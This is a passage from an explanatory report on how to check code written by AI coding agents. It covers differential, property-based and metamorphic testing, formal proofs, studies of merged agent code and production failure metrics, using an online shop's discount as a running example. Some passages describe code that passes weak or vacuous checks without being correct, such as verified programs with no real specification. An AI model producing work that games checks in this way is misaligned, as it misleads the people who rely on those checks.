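Regehr's best result concerns LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit. Before a program runs, one of LLVM's analyses works out which binary digits of a number are certain. For example, if two numbers are both even, each ends in the binary digit 0, so their sum does too. The analysis needs a small routine for each operation, such as addition, to work out which digits of the result are certain. The routine has to be sound, so it must never mark a digit as certain when it isn't. It should also be precise, finding as many of the certain digits as possible.

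Either goal is easy to reach alone. A routine that never marks a digit as certain is sound but useless, and one that marks every digit as certain misses nothing but is often wrong. Regehr's tools checked both goals, so Codex couldn't improve one result by sacrificing the other. He set no limit on length, and the routines Codex wrote were rather large.

The shop could pair checks in the same way. Code that never gives a discount would pass a check that nobody gets more than 10% off, but it would fail a check that every order over £100 gets some discount.

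Regehr's other success story is JustHTML, a Python program that reads the code of web pages. Its author had a coding agent develop it against a large existing test suite, and later added a fuzzer (a tool that feeds a program many unusual inputs) and a speed check. Despite the tests, the agent chose a poor overall structure, and the author had to guide it through the repairs.

Both projects started with an unusually good definition of "correct", based on mathematics for the compiler routines and on a detailed public standard with existing tests for HTML. Regehr knows of no good automatic check for software structure, needless duplication or a polished interface, and he expects fuzzers to miss many security flaws. He considers code from early-2026 agents generally unsuitable where those qualities matter.

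### Comparison with a program that already works

A company that replaces an old program has a ready-made source of expected results. The technique is called differential testing, and it works like this:

1. Choose an input, such as a basket or a day's transactions.
2. Run the old and the new program on it under the same conditions.
3. Remove differences that don't matter, such as spacing in a message.
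4. Compare the outputs, and investigate any disagreement.

The Ladybird browser project used this method when it moved part of its JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages, from the language C++ to Rust. Kling (2026) directed coding agents through hundreds of small prompts and required the new code's output to match the old code's byte for byte. The port came to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks, while he would have expected it to take months by hand. According to Ladybird (2026), the new code caused no regressions in 52,898 tests from a standard JavaScript suite and 12,461 of the project's own.

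Business programs are harder to compare because they depend on databases and other systems. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes how American Express handles this when it moves programs from COBOL, an old language still common in finance, to Java. The company replaces every outside system with a stand-in that gives both programs the same prepared replies. A conventional program translates the COBOL. AI agents help to reach untested parts of the code and repair the translator, but ordinary code decides whether the two versions agree by comparing which parts of each program ran, which outside operations they requested and what state they ended in.

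A follow-up study, *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues, 2026), applied the approach to a program of 33,429 lines. It reports that agents built 849 test cases, which covered 78.1% of the program's branches (the alternative paths at each decision). The comparison exposed 61 defects in the Java. After repairs, the two versions agreed on all 849 cases.

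Agreement shows that the new program is compatible with the old one, which may itself be wrong. Ferenczi and colleagues write that "parity preserves bugs". They want this in a migration because people come to rely on odd behaviour that was never part of the original plan.

### How many mistakes would the comparison catch?

Perfect agreement on 849 cases could simply mean that the cases are too easy. Mutation testing, which SWE-ABS used to strengthen benchmark tests, can measure this. A tool plants one deliberate fault at a time in the code, and the share of faults that the tests detect indicates how strong the tests are.

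Ferenczi and colleagues planted 450 faults in the Java, 45 each of ten kinds. Their comparison detected 214, or 47.6%. Some of the faults were in code that no test case ran, so this table counts only those that the cases reached, for seven of the ten kinds:

| Planted fault | Reached | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a write to a file | 43 | 43 |
| Deleted a call to another part of the program | 40 | 40 |
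| Reversed a condition | 42 | 39 |
| Changed a comparison | 43 | 22 |
| Swapped "and" and "or" | 45 | 13 |
| Changed the sign of a stored decimal number | 37 | 6 |
| Changed rounding or precision | 35 | 0 |

The comparison caught every deleted write and every deleted call that the test cases reached. It missed every change to rounding or precision, a serious gap for software that handles money. The main cause seems to be the choice of inputs. Of the 32 escaped faults the researchers examined, six made no difference to the program's behaviour, and the other 26 would have shown up only with values missing from the relevant test cases. Similarly, three items at £33.35 can reveal a rounding error that the shop's £120 basket can't. For many file writes, the comparison also checked only that the write took place, not what the program wrote.

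The 47.6% figure shows that two programs can agree on every test while more than half of such faults would go unnoticed. It doesn't predict what share of an agent's mistakes the comparison would catch, because agents don't make the ten kinds of mistake equally often.

### Properties of the discount

If there is no old program to compare with, a company can check statements that should be true of every output. This is property-based testing:

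1. Somebody states a property, such as "the amounts on the receipt add up to the total".
2. A generator produces many valid inputs, here random baskets.
3. The test runs the program on each basket and checks the property.
4. When a basket breaks the property, the tool looks for a smaller one that also breaks it, so that the cause is easier to see.

Nobody has to calculate what any basket should cost. Three properties seem safe for the shop, and each can catch a real mistake:

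| Property | A mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| The line amounts add up to the total | Three items at £33.35 appear as £30.02 each, which makes £90.06, but the customer pays £90.05 |
| The order of the items doesn't matter | The code starts discounting at the item that takes the running total past £100, so £80 then £40 costs £116, but £40 then £80 costs £112 |
| A full refund returns what the customer paid | The checkout rounds the total and charges £90.05, but the refund program rounds each line and returns £90.06 |

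The first property reveals the one-penny discrepancy but doesn't determine how to correct it. The shop could charge £90.06, or keep the total at £90.05 and print one of the lines as £30.01.

None of the three properties shows whether the £100 threshold applies to the whole order or to each item. The basket with one item at £120 and one at £20, for example, comes to £126 if the threshold applies to the whole order and £128 if it applies to each item. Either way, the receipt adds up, the total stays the same when the items are rearranged, and the full amount can be refunded. Testing a million random baskets would not distinguish a program that uses one rule from a program that uses the other, because both satisfy all three properties.

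### Can agents find the properties themselves?

Agents can write property-based tests at low cost. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 read 100 popular Python packages, propose properties and test them. It produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 of the higher-rated reports and judged 56% to be real bugs. From this, they estimate that each real bug cost about $10 to find.

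One of the properties was that Easter falls on a Sunday. When a date library used the older Julian calendar, its Easter dates in some years were not Sundays. The agent had no way to tell whether this was a mistake or an unusual decision, and it reported a bug. The library's maintainers replied that the result was intended, because the Julian calendar differs from the modern one, though they agreed that it was confusing.

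*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) is newer and covers a wider range of software, including databases, compilers and a job scheduler. The researchers used Claude Opus 5 to test ten programs and sent 180 bug reports to their maintainers, who have confirmed 109, rejected 3 and not yet answered the rest. Of the 109, 65 were new, and other people had independently reported the remaining 44. Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes or similar failures. The other 156 concerned wrong results, which a program can produce without showing an error.

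One wrong result came from the scheduler, cronie. Its manual explains how to schedule a job for every second day of the week, counting from Sunday, so the job should never run on a Monday. The agent wrote a 92-line model of the manual's rules and compared its output with the times cronie listed. For one period, cronie's list included midnight on a Monday. A business rule about payment dates or delivery days could fail the same way.

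The method suited these programs because people had documented what the programs should do. Naziri and colleagues found that 78% of the agent's tests checked a property stated in the documentation. An agent would have much less to base its tests on at a company that hasn't written down its rules.

Documentation isn't always enough, either. The cronie manual explains which lines of a settings file define jobs and which define variables, but the program doesn't report how it has read a given line. To find out, the agent filled the file with 1,000 variables, the most cronie allows, and added the line in question. If cronie reported an error, it had read the line as one more variable. Business software can be just as hard to observe if it records that somebody approved an invoice but not which rule made the approval necessary.

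### Relations between two results

Metamorphic testing also works without an expected result. A tester runs the program on one input, changes the input in a known way, runs the program again and checks how the two outputs relate. The shop's rule about the order of items is a metamorphic relation, since checking it means comparing two runs with the same items in a different order.

Researchers have used the method on tax software, where working out the right answer for one person can take an expert a long time. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from US tax law, under which a blind taxpayer should owe no more than an otherwise identical sighted one. Testers can check this without knowing the correct amount for either person. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025)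 reports that relations like this revealed that an open-source tax program had not correctly adopted a change in the law.

Simple relations can miss large errors. In an example from Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues, a single person pays 10% on the first $11,600 of income and 12% on the next bracket, so someone with $20,000 owes $2,168. A faulty program that charges 12% on everything would calculate $2,400, yet it still satisfies the relation "more income never means less tax". To catch the error, the researchers compare rates of change. Going from $10,000 to $11,000 should add $100 of tax and going from $20,000 to $21,000 should add $120, but the faulty program adds $120 both times.

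Researchers built a team of AI agents that writes tax software and tests it with such relations. Using the small model GPT-4o mini, the agents had a worst pass rate of 45%, compared with 9% to 15% for larger models working alone. The models are old, and the result reflects all of the agents' work, not just the tests.

A plausible relation can also be false. "Adding an item never lowers the total" fails for an order of £100.00, which gets no discount, because adding a 5p bag qualifies the order for one and lowers the total to about £90.05. The correct program would therefore fail this check, while the incorrect program that applies the threshold to each item would pass, since every extra item adds to its total. An agent that trusted the relation would change correct code until it was wrong. The failure could still help a person by prompting them to ask whether the shop wants a 5p bag to save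 customers almost £10.

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) calls this the method's perennial weakness, since people usually guess relations or derive them from existing material. It names one exception, programs that search for the best plan under given constraints, which have relations that are mathematically certain to hold. For instance, giving a purchasing program one more supplier to choose from can't raise the lowest possible cost.

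AI models often propose relations that don't work. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three models write relations for software libraries and checked each one by hand. Of 3,475 relations, 77.3% were applicable. The models then built 12,351 test programs from them, and about half were valid. These triggered 1,528 distinct crashes, but a crash can come from a faulty relation rather than a bug in the library.

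### Proof for every input

However many baskets a test generates, it leaves others untried. Formal verification covers all of them with a mathematical proof:

1. Somebody writes a specification in a formal language. For the discount, it might state that if the prices add up to more than £100, the total is 90% of the sum, rounded half up to the penny, and otherwise the total is the sum.
2. A person or an agent writes the program.
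3. A person or an agent writes a proof that the program meets the specification for every possible basket.
4. A proof checker, such as the one in the language Lean, examines each step and accepts the proof only if every step follows.

Until recently, the proofs were the main obstacle. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), models produced verified programs for 82.2% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, but for only 26.8% in Lean. *VeriContest* (2026) reported in May that, on about 1,000 competitive-programming problems, the best model wrote correct code for 97.5% and a correct specification for 57.2%. When given both the code and the specification, it could prove that the code met the specification for only 13.8%.

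In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned 1,007 problems into 1,325 theorems, and by October Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all of them. The typical proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. Part of the improvement over the original benchmark results came from feedback. Models in the original benchmark had one attempt at each proof, whereas these agents could submit up to 40 versions and read the errors after each, although most proofs needed only one. Even the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 proved the ten most expensive theorems at a high enough effort setting.

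Larger programs are still difficult. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 projects, each with several connected parts, and asked them to write the code and prove that it met every specification. One example close to business software is a bank ledger's specification that a newly created account has a balance of zero. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of all the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects within the 90-minute limit. The study tested no model as recent as Opus 5.5, so these results may already understate what agents can do.

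### What can a proof leave out?

A verifier's approval is weak evidence that a program is correct if the specification requires little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun an earlier method for producing verified code. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on a set of short programming tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be. For these programs, the verifier had confirmed more basic facts, such as that the program eventually stops.

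A statement can also be too weak, like the one in Lahiri's example that an empty result always satisfied. In the shop, code that charges nothing would provably satisfy "the total is never negative and never more than the list prices". Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires each proof to refer to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. The most likely reason is that the specifications didn't capture the task, though some of the tests may have been wrong.

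Proofs of correct results don't cover speed or memory use either. *AxDafny* (2026) reports that only 6 of 52 verified solutions to medium-difficulty programming problems passed the benchmark's tests. Of the rest, 44 took too long and 2 used too much memory.

Formal methods can reveal contradictions in a specification. When Ye and colleagues let agents prove that no program could satisfy a given set of requirements, the proofs exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. The same approach would show that the shop can't have both its discount on orders over £100 and a guarantee that adding an item never lowers the total, but the shop would still have to decide which to give up.

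### Gradual release

Real customers produce combinations that no test writer thought of, so companies often release a change in stages. At first, the new program can run on copies of real orders while customers still get the old program's results. Then the company moves a small share of customers to the new program and watches for trouble. If there is none, it increases the share. Otherwise it rolls back, returning everyone to the old version. Ferenczi and colleagues note that in migrations, both systems must often run under strict evaluation until the company trusts the new one enough to switch.

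The rarer the fault, the longer a stage should last. If a fault affects a share *q* of orders, the chance that *n* orders include at least one affected order is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a fault in one order per thousand, a stage with 500 orders has a 39% chance of including an affected order, and a stage with 3,000 orders has a 95% chance.

Monitoring easily detects crashes, slow pages and a sudden fall in sales, but it won't detect an order that costs £120 instead of £108 unless something compares it with the correct price. The old checkout can supply that price while it runs alongside the new one, but not for a discount it never offered. Without a correct price to compare against, the shop depends on complaints. Customers who are overcharged may complain, but those who are undercharged probably won't, so undercharging could last much longer than overcharging.

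A rollback restores the old code but doesn't undo what the new code did. The shop would still have to refund customers, correct invoices and perhaps amend a tax return. Staged release therefore works better for changes whose effects are easy to reverse, such as page layout, than for changes to payments or payroll.

### Which parts of business software have good oracles?

The techniques work best where the right answer exists somewhere outside the new code and in a precise form:

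| Part of the system | Where the right answer comes from | What the checks can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ledgers | Accounting rules, such as debits equal to credits | A correct amount in the wrong account |
| Migrations | The old system | The old system's mistakes, rare inputs, rounding |
| Calculations fixed by law | Published rates, thresholds and examples | Unclear provisions and recent changes |
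| New features | The people who asked for them | Anything they forgot or left ambiguous |
| Workflows, such as approvals | Company policy, if somebody has written it down | Unwritten habits and conflicting policies |
| Exceptions | Often a person's judgement of the case | Most cases that nobody foresaw |

A company can automate much of the checking in the first three rows. It could check that every ledger entry balances, compare a migrated payroll program with the old one, and prove that a tax calculation follows the published bands. The payroll comparison needs inputs close to rounding points and thresholds, because the results at American Express suggest that ordinary cases miss errors at those points.

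The other three rows depend more on people. For workflows, a checker can enforce an approval policy as strictly as ERP-Bench enforces its purchasing rules, but only after an expert has stated the policy. Exceptions are hard to check even in a migration. Ferenczi and colleagues certified only runs that ended successfully, so their 849 cases don't cover what the program does when it fails.

The computing for these checks costs little compared with paying a programmer. Naziri and colleagues spent about $2.20 on model fees for each feature the agent tested, and proofs for small programs cost little more than a dollar. The migration at American Express used 203 million tokens (the units of text that models process) over several weeks, but rerunning all 849 comparisons takes only about 12 minutes, so the company can repeat them after every change.

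People's time costs more. Somebody has to investigate the failures, and only 9 of 30 sampled failures from Naziri and colleagues' tests were real faults. An AI agent can remove many of the false alarms before people read the remaining reports, as one did for these researchers, but it may also discard real faults. Specifications take expert time as well. The proofs in Serbanuta and colleagues' study were cheap partly because experts had already reviewed the specifications. The researchers don't yet know how well the method will work on customers' software, where somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

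This effort is most worthwhile for rules that last. A company can reuse the checks on its ledger for years, each time an agent changes the code. For a discount that runs for one weekend, it may be cheaper to have someone who knows the offer read the code and try a few shopping baskets.

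## What happens to agent-written code after it is merged into a project?

Some mistakes get past every test and reviewer and go unnoticed for months. Public repositories are a good place to look for them because Git, the program most projects use to track changes, keeps every commit, which is a saved set of changes with an author, a date and a short message. Researchers can therefore check whether anybody repaired, rewrote or removed an agent's change after a project merged it.

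They measure several things, and most of them are not defects:

| Measure | What researchers count | How it relates to defects |
|---|---|---|
| Bug-causing changes | Changes that a later bug fix leads back to | Aims at real defects, but only those that somebody noticed and fixed |
| Reverts | Changes that somebody undid | Some were defective, others merely unwanted |
| Rework, or churn | Later edits to the same code | Often new features, not repairs |
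| Static-analysis warnings | Suspicious patterns that a program finds by reading the code without running it | Mostly about upkeep, and some are false alarms |
| Complexity | Branches, loops and nesting | Makes code harder to understand, but is not a fault |

### How can researchers tell that an agent wrote the code?

In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) list the main traces that agents often leave: a file of instructions for the agent, a commit message that names it as co-author, a branch name typical of agents, or an account that belongs to the agent. From such traces, they estimate that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026.

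Many studies start from AIDev, the public collection of agents' pull requests that Banik and colleagues searched for weak tests. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) corrected some of its labels in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* by checking the branch name, then the account that opened the pull request, then the author of its first commit. If they found no sign of an agent or another bot, they counted the pull request as human.

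That last rule counts some agent-written code as human, because users can switch the traces off. Claude Code has a setting that removes them from commits, and Codex users can change the branch name. People also edit agents' pull requests before merging them, so some of the code counted as agent-written is partly human. Both errors tend to make the two groups look more alike than they are.

### Tracing a bug back to its cause

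Suppose that in March an agent at the online shop writes code that compares each item's price with £100. In June a programmer changes that line to compare the order's total, and calls the commit "Fix discount". The standard tracing method, known as SZZ after its inventors' initials, works backwards from the June commit:

1. Find the commits that fixed bugs, usually by searching their messages for words such as "fix" or "crash".
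2. List the lines that each fix changed or deleted.
3. Look up the earlier commit that last touched each of those lines, using Git's `blame` command.
4. Treat that commit as the cause, and check whether an agent or a person wrote it.

Here the method correctly finds the March commit. If somebody had renamed a variable on the same line in May, a basic version of SZZ would pick the May commit instead.

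When a fix only adds lines, SZZ has no changed or deleted lines to trace back. For example, if an agent forgets to make the shop's checkout call the discount function, the fix only adds that call, and SZZ may never trace the bug to the agent. *AgentSZZ* (2026) cites research on the Linux kernel in which 17.47% of bug fixes only added lines and another 7.20% repaired a different file from the one that caused the bug.

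A keyword search for bug fixes also makes mistakes. For example, it would count "Fix typo on receipt" because the description contains "fix". In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) had people label the purpose of 618 code changes and compared those labels with the results of automatic methods. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, keyword rules scored 0.38. Three language models scored 0.69 to 0.72, about as high as the agreement between two people.

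Language models can also trace bugs to the commits that introduced them. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026), an agent that searches the project's history had an F1 score of 0.81 on Linux bugs and 0.65 on bugs from Apache projects. F1 combines the share of named commits that had caused a bug with the share of bug-causing commits that the agent found. However accurate the tool, this method misses bugs that nobody has fixed.

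### Do agents cause more bugs than people?

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. The researchers took 2,275 merged pull requests from agents and 2,275 from people, all from popular Python projects and matched by project and calendar quarter. They divided the period in which each project used agents into four equal parts and used the SZZ algorithm to trace bug fixes back to the commits that caused the bugs. In every part, a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's contained a bug-causing commit. The difference was statistically significant only in the last part, when it was still very small.

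Their tracing tool is not accurate enough to settle the question. When other researchers tested it earlier, about six in ten of the commits it flagged had not caused the bug, and it missed a third of those that had. If such errors affect both groups equally, they hide part of any real difference. The agents may also have had safer work, since their most common tasks were documentation, dependency management and testing, and changes to documentation are very unlikely to break a program.

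Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also found that the agents' rate fell between the second and third parts. They suggest that better models or more experienced reviewers may explain the drop, but people also had less time to discover bugs in the later changes.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) covers 180 million repositories with a cruder measure. For each bug fix by a person, it checks who made the previous commit to the same file. If Claude Code wrote 20% of a project's commits, and those commits were as likely as any others to come before a fix, they would precede about 20% of the fixes. Claude Code's commits preceded fixes at 0.33 times the expected rate, which would be 6.6% of the fixes in this example. The ratios for two other agents, OpenHands and Aider, were 0.38 and 0.56. In a sample of 357 cases, this measure agreed with line-by-line tracing 99% of the time about whether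 an AI system or a person had made the change.

These ratios leave out every bug that an agent fixed. According to Rahman and colleagues, a study by Takerngsaksiri and others found that most follow-up fixes to agents' pull requests came from the same agent. If developers usually send an agent's bugs back to the agent, a count of human fixes will make its code look too reliable.

Other studies suggest instead that agents' code needs more repairs than people's. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites research in which 3.68% of agents' pull requests led to a fix within 30 days, a higher share than for people's. Xia and Miller tracked every line added to 182 repositories for up to a year. They found that agents' lines disappeared about as fast as people's, but were about 1.5 times as likely at any given time to undergo a change classified as a repair. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same design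 to their own data, the result for repairs depended on how they classified the changes.

The evidence on actual bugs is therefore mixed, and the methods are too error-prone to show whether merged agent code has more or fewer bugs than human code.

### Reverts and rework

A revert is easier to recognise than the cause of a bug. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged pull requests from AIDev for 90 days each:

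| Author | Pull requests followed | Reverted | Median size of a pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 63 lines |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 495 lines |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 96 lines |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% | 52 lines |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 76 lines |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 61 lines |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people, and they differed in opposite directions. An average for "AI code" would hide this.

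Kraishan found a similar spread in defect-prone patterns, such as passwords or other credentials written directly into the code. These credentials appeared in 0.5% of pull requests from Codex, 2.2% of those from people and 3.3% of those from Claude Code. Across all eight kinds of security pattern, the rate was 2.9% for the agents together, 4.6% for people and 9.5% for Claude Code alone. Claude Code's pull requests are much larger, so each one contains more code that could match. The search only matches text, so it cannot confirm that any of these potential vulnerabilities could be exploited.

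The revert rates are also rough. Kraishan looked for revert wording in later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. This method could count a commit that undid someone else's change to the same file, and it misses code that a developer rewrote without mentioning a revert. The human and agent pull requests also come from different mixes of projects. The 810 projects that supplied the human pull requests supplied only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests, far fewer than the Codex total alone. Some of the gap between Codex and people may therefore reflect differences in how often projects revert code.

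Kraishan measured rework by counting later commits to the most-changed file and dividing by the size of the original change. The median was 0.5 commits per 100 changed lines for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. The size of the original changes alone could explain most of that difference. Three later commits give a rate of 5.8 for a change of 52 lines but only 0.6 for a change of 495. Before the division by size, Claude Code's commit counts were barely lower than people's.

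Rahman and colleagues tested how much such choices affect the answer by following 854,139 lines from 215 projects and running 88 versions of the analysis. The versions differed in choices such as what counted as a change and whether to compare code across projects or within them. Code from agents that developers supervise closely, mostly Copilot, tended to stay unmodified for longer than human code. For Devin, which works more independently, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that people or agents modified its code sooner than human code. But those analyses treated every line as separate evidence, so a single decision to delete a 5,000-line file would count as 5,000 events. After the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

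How long code survives is weak evidence of whether it is correct. The shop's item-by-item discount could stay unchanged for years because nobody noticed the mistake, and developers have to replace even a correct VAT rate when the law changes.

### What kinds of fault do agents leave behind?

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) reports a large static analysis of commits by AI coding assistants. For every assistant, more than 15% of commits introduced at least one issue. Of these issues, 89.3% were code smells, which are minor problems that suggest code will be hard to maintain, such as a function that takes a value and never uses it.

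The remaining issues concerned correctness and security. The most frequent correctness issue, at 4.9% of the total, was a reference to something undefined, which can stop a program when it reaches that line. Devin introduced one such error into the web-scraping tool Firecrawl. The most frequent security issue, at 1.0%, was an unsafe way of inserting values into text. Of the issues the researchers tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code.

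Static analysis would find nothing wrong with the item-by-item discount, because the code is tidy and every name in it is defined. Research that starts from known bugs finds different problems. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that earlier studies most often reported functional bugs, in which the program does the wrong thing, and stability bugs. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe a study by Tambon and others of 333 bugs in AI-written Python. The most common bugs came from misreading the request and missing unusual cases, and developers also considered these the hardest to find and repair. The models in that study are old, but newer agents still make both mistakes on business tasks.

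### What happens to a project that adopts an AI editor?

Static analysis can also measure a whole project before and after it starts using AI, but a project that adopts a new tool may be growing quickly anyway. A method called difference-in-differences uses similar projects that didn't adopt the tool to estimate what would have happened without it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that warnings rise from 1,000 to 1,560 in projects that adopt a tool, and from 1,000 to 1,200 in similar projects that don't. Without the tool, the adopters would presumably have reached 1,200 too. Researchers would attribute the other 360 warnings to the tool, a 30% increase over 1,200. This holds only if warnings would have changed the same way in both groups without the tool. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether warnings in the two groups changed in parallel before adoption.

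*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The study compared 806 projects that had added a Cursor settings file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 matched projects that had the same main language and similar recent activity. The two groups passed the check for parallel paths.

After the projects adopted AI coding agents, they had 30.3% more static-analysis warnings than they would otherwise have had, and code complexity was 41.6% higher. Both increases lasted. The projects also added three to five times as many lines of code as expected in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months.

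Much of the increase in warnings came from having more code. When He and colleagues adjusted for the size of each code base, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, and the increase in complexity shrank to about 9%. A company might accept more warnings if the extra code is useful. The remaining increase in complexity is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that code written with Cursor was more complicated than other code in projects of similar size.

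He and colleagues also found that rising complexity slows later work. But complexity would have had to grow about threefold to cancel out the speed gained from Cursor, so they suspect many developers became frustrated and used it less. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the study compares Cursor with normal practice at the time, not with work done without AI.

### Starting with agents or with an AI editor

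Agarwal and colleagues applied the same method to agents that open their own pull requests. They separated projects whose first visible AI tool was such an agent from projects that had already used an AI editor:

| Change after adopting agents | Agents first (401 projects) | AI editor first (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +77% | −6%* |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19%* |
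| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from no change.

Projects whose first AI tool was an agent sped up, while those that already used an AI editor gained little or no speed. Code complexity rose in both groups. Faster growth can't easily explain the rise in the editor-first group, because these projects did not add more lines than their comparison group. But their complexity was already higher than expected two months before they adopted agents, so they may not have been on a parallel path with the comparison projects, of which there were only 73. The figures for agent-first projects are more trustworthy, though Agarwal and colleagues found some differences before adoption there too.

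### Is agent code harder to build on?

Higher complexity would matter less if later changes were just as easy to make. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a controlled experiment with four agents and four benchmarks. It compared how well the agents solved later tasks when they built on agent code and on human code. Starting from agent code lowered the success rate by up to 13.1%. The clearest warning signs were changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors.

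An agent might make the shop's checkout treat a missing price as zero, when a person would have made it stop with an error. The current tests could pass either way, but a later feature that relies on the error would fail.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) suggests that undetected mistakes cause most of the damage. Agent code that had passed verification was nearly as good to build on as human code. But when an agent missed a mistake, it built all its later work on that mistake, and agents asked to review code could barely tell correct code from incorrect code. A single outside message that something was wrong undid part of the damage, while a fresh start without that message did not. Companies therefore have reason to check each change before the agent builds on it.

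Agents did the later work in both experiments, so the results don't show how hard people would find the same code to maintain.

### Do written instructions help?

Many projects now keep files that tell agents about their coding standards, structure and rules. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divided the projects from Agarwal and colleagues' study by whether they had such files. Among agent-first projects, complexity rose by 53% in those without instructions and by 27% in those with them. Warnings rose 1.7 times as much in the projects without instructions. Commits increased by 28% to 38% with or without instructions.

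This does not show that the files caused the difference. A team that writes instructions for its agents may also review code more carefully or use better models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues say so and present the result as a hypothesis for others to test.

The files may well cause part of the difference, since instructions improved the style of agents' code in the experiment by Orlanski and colleagues. But the instructions didn't improve correctness, and complexity and warnings don't measure bugs, so a company shouldn't expect a file of coding standards to prevent wrong prices. A file that specified whether the £100 threshold applies to the whole order might help more.

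### How much of this applies to private business code?

The typical project in the Cursor study had three contributors, and many open-source projects have no staff whose job is to check quality. Companies often require code reviews and tests, which, according to He and colleagues, could stop some problems before they build up. Companies can also require developers to keep using a tool that volunteers would abandon. The effects on speed and complexity could therefore be quite different in a company.

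Outside users of popular open-source projects read the code and report bugs in public. A payroll program may have only a handful of users, none of whom can see how it calculates a deduction. It also contains more rules than those projects do that exist only in contracts or in people's heads, and static analysis cannot detect mistakes in how code applies those rules. A low rate of recorded fixes in public projects is therefore weak evidence that agents handle such rules correctly.

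Private projects don't necessarily give their agents better guidance than public ones. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues developed their classification on 441 private repositories from 27 companies, and 294 of these had no instructions of the kinds the researchers were looking for. Most of the data in the studies of public projects dates from 2025, before the current agents existed.

A company can apply the same methods to its own code history with fewer errors. It can require every agent to label its commits, so nobody has to guess who wrote them. To find bugs, it can start from support tickets and accounting corrections instead of searching commit messages for the word "fix". If a customer complains about a wrong discount, somebody can record which change caused the error, even when the repair only added a missing line.

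## Do companies that use AI coding tools have fewer or more failures in production?

Surveys and vendors' analyses of their customers' data suggest that companies have more failures in total when they use AI heavily, but it is much less clear whether each change has become riskier. Outsiders rely mostly on these sources because the information is in companies' own records of deployments (releases of new code to users) and incidents (outages or malfunctions that reach users). Public repositories record bug fixes and reverts, but they don't show how often a change takes a company's checkout offline.

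### More failures or a higher failure rate?

DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, has studied how companies deliver software for more than a decade. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) uses two measures of what it calls instability:

- The change failure rate is the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, such as a rollback or an urgent fix.
- The rework rate is the share of deployments that nobody planned and that happened because of an incident in production.

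DORA added the rework rate in 2024 because the change failure rate did not rise and fall with DORA's other measures (Stephens, 2025, *DORA 2025*).

A failure rate can fall while the number of failures rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the online shop adopts a coding agent and releases three times as many changes:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments a month | 100 | 300 |
| Failed deployments | 10 | 18 |
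| Change failure rate | 10% | 6% |

Each deployment is now safer, but customers run into almost twice as many failures.

The change failure rate also depends on how the shop groups changes into releases. If it had released the original 100 changes in 25 batches, and the ten faults had been in ten different batches, the rate would have been 40% with the same code.

Neither measure counts mistakes that nobody notices, such as the item-by-item discount if no customer complains. A low failure rate is therefore good evidence that a system stays up but weak evidence that it charges the right prices.

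### DORA's survey of 2025

DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. It scored each person's AI adoption from their answers about how much they relied on AI at work, how much they trusted its output and how often they turned to it when they had a problem. It then compared people with similar traits, working environments and processes.

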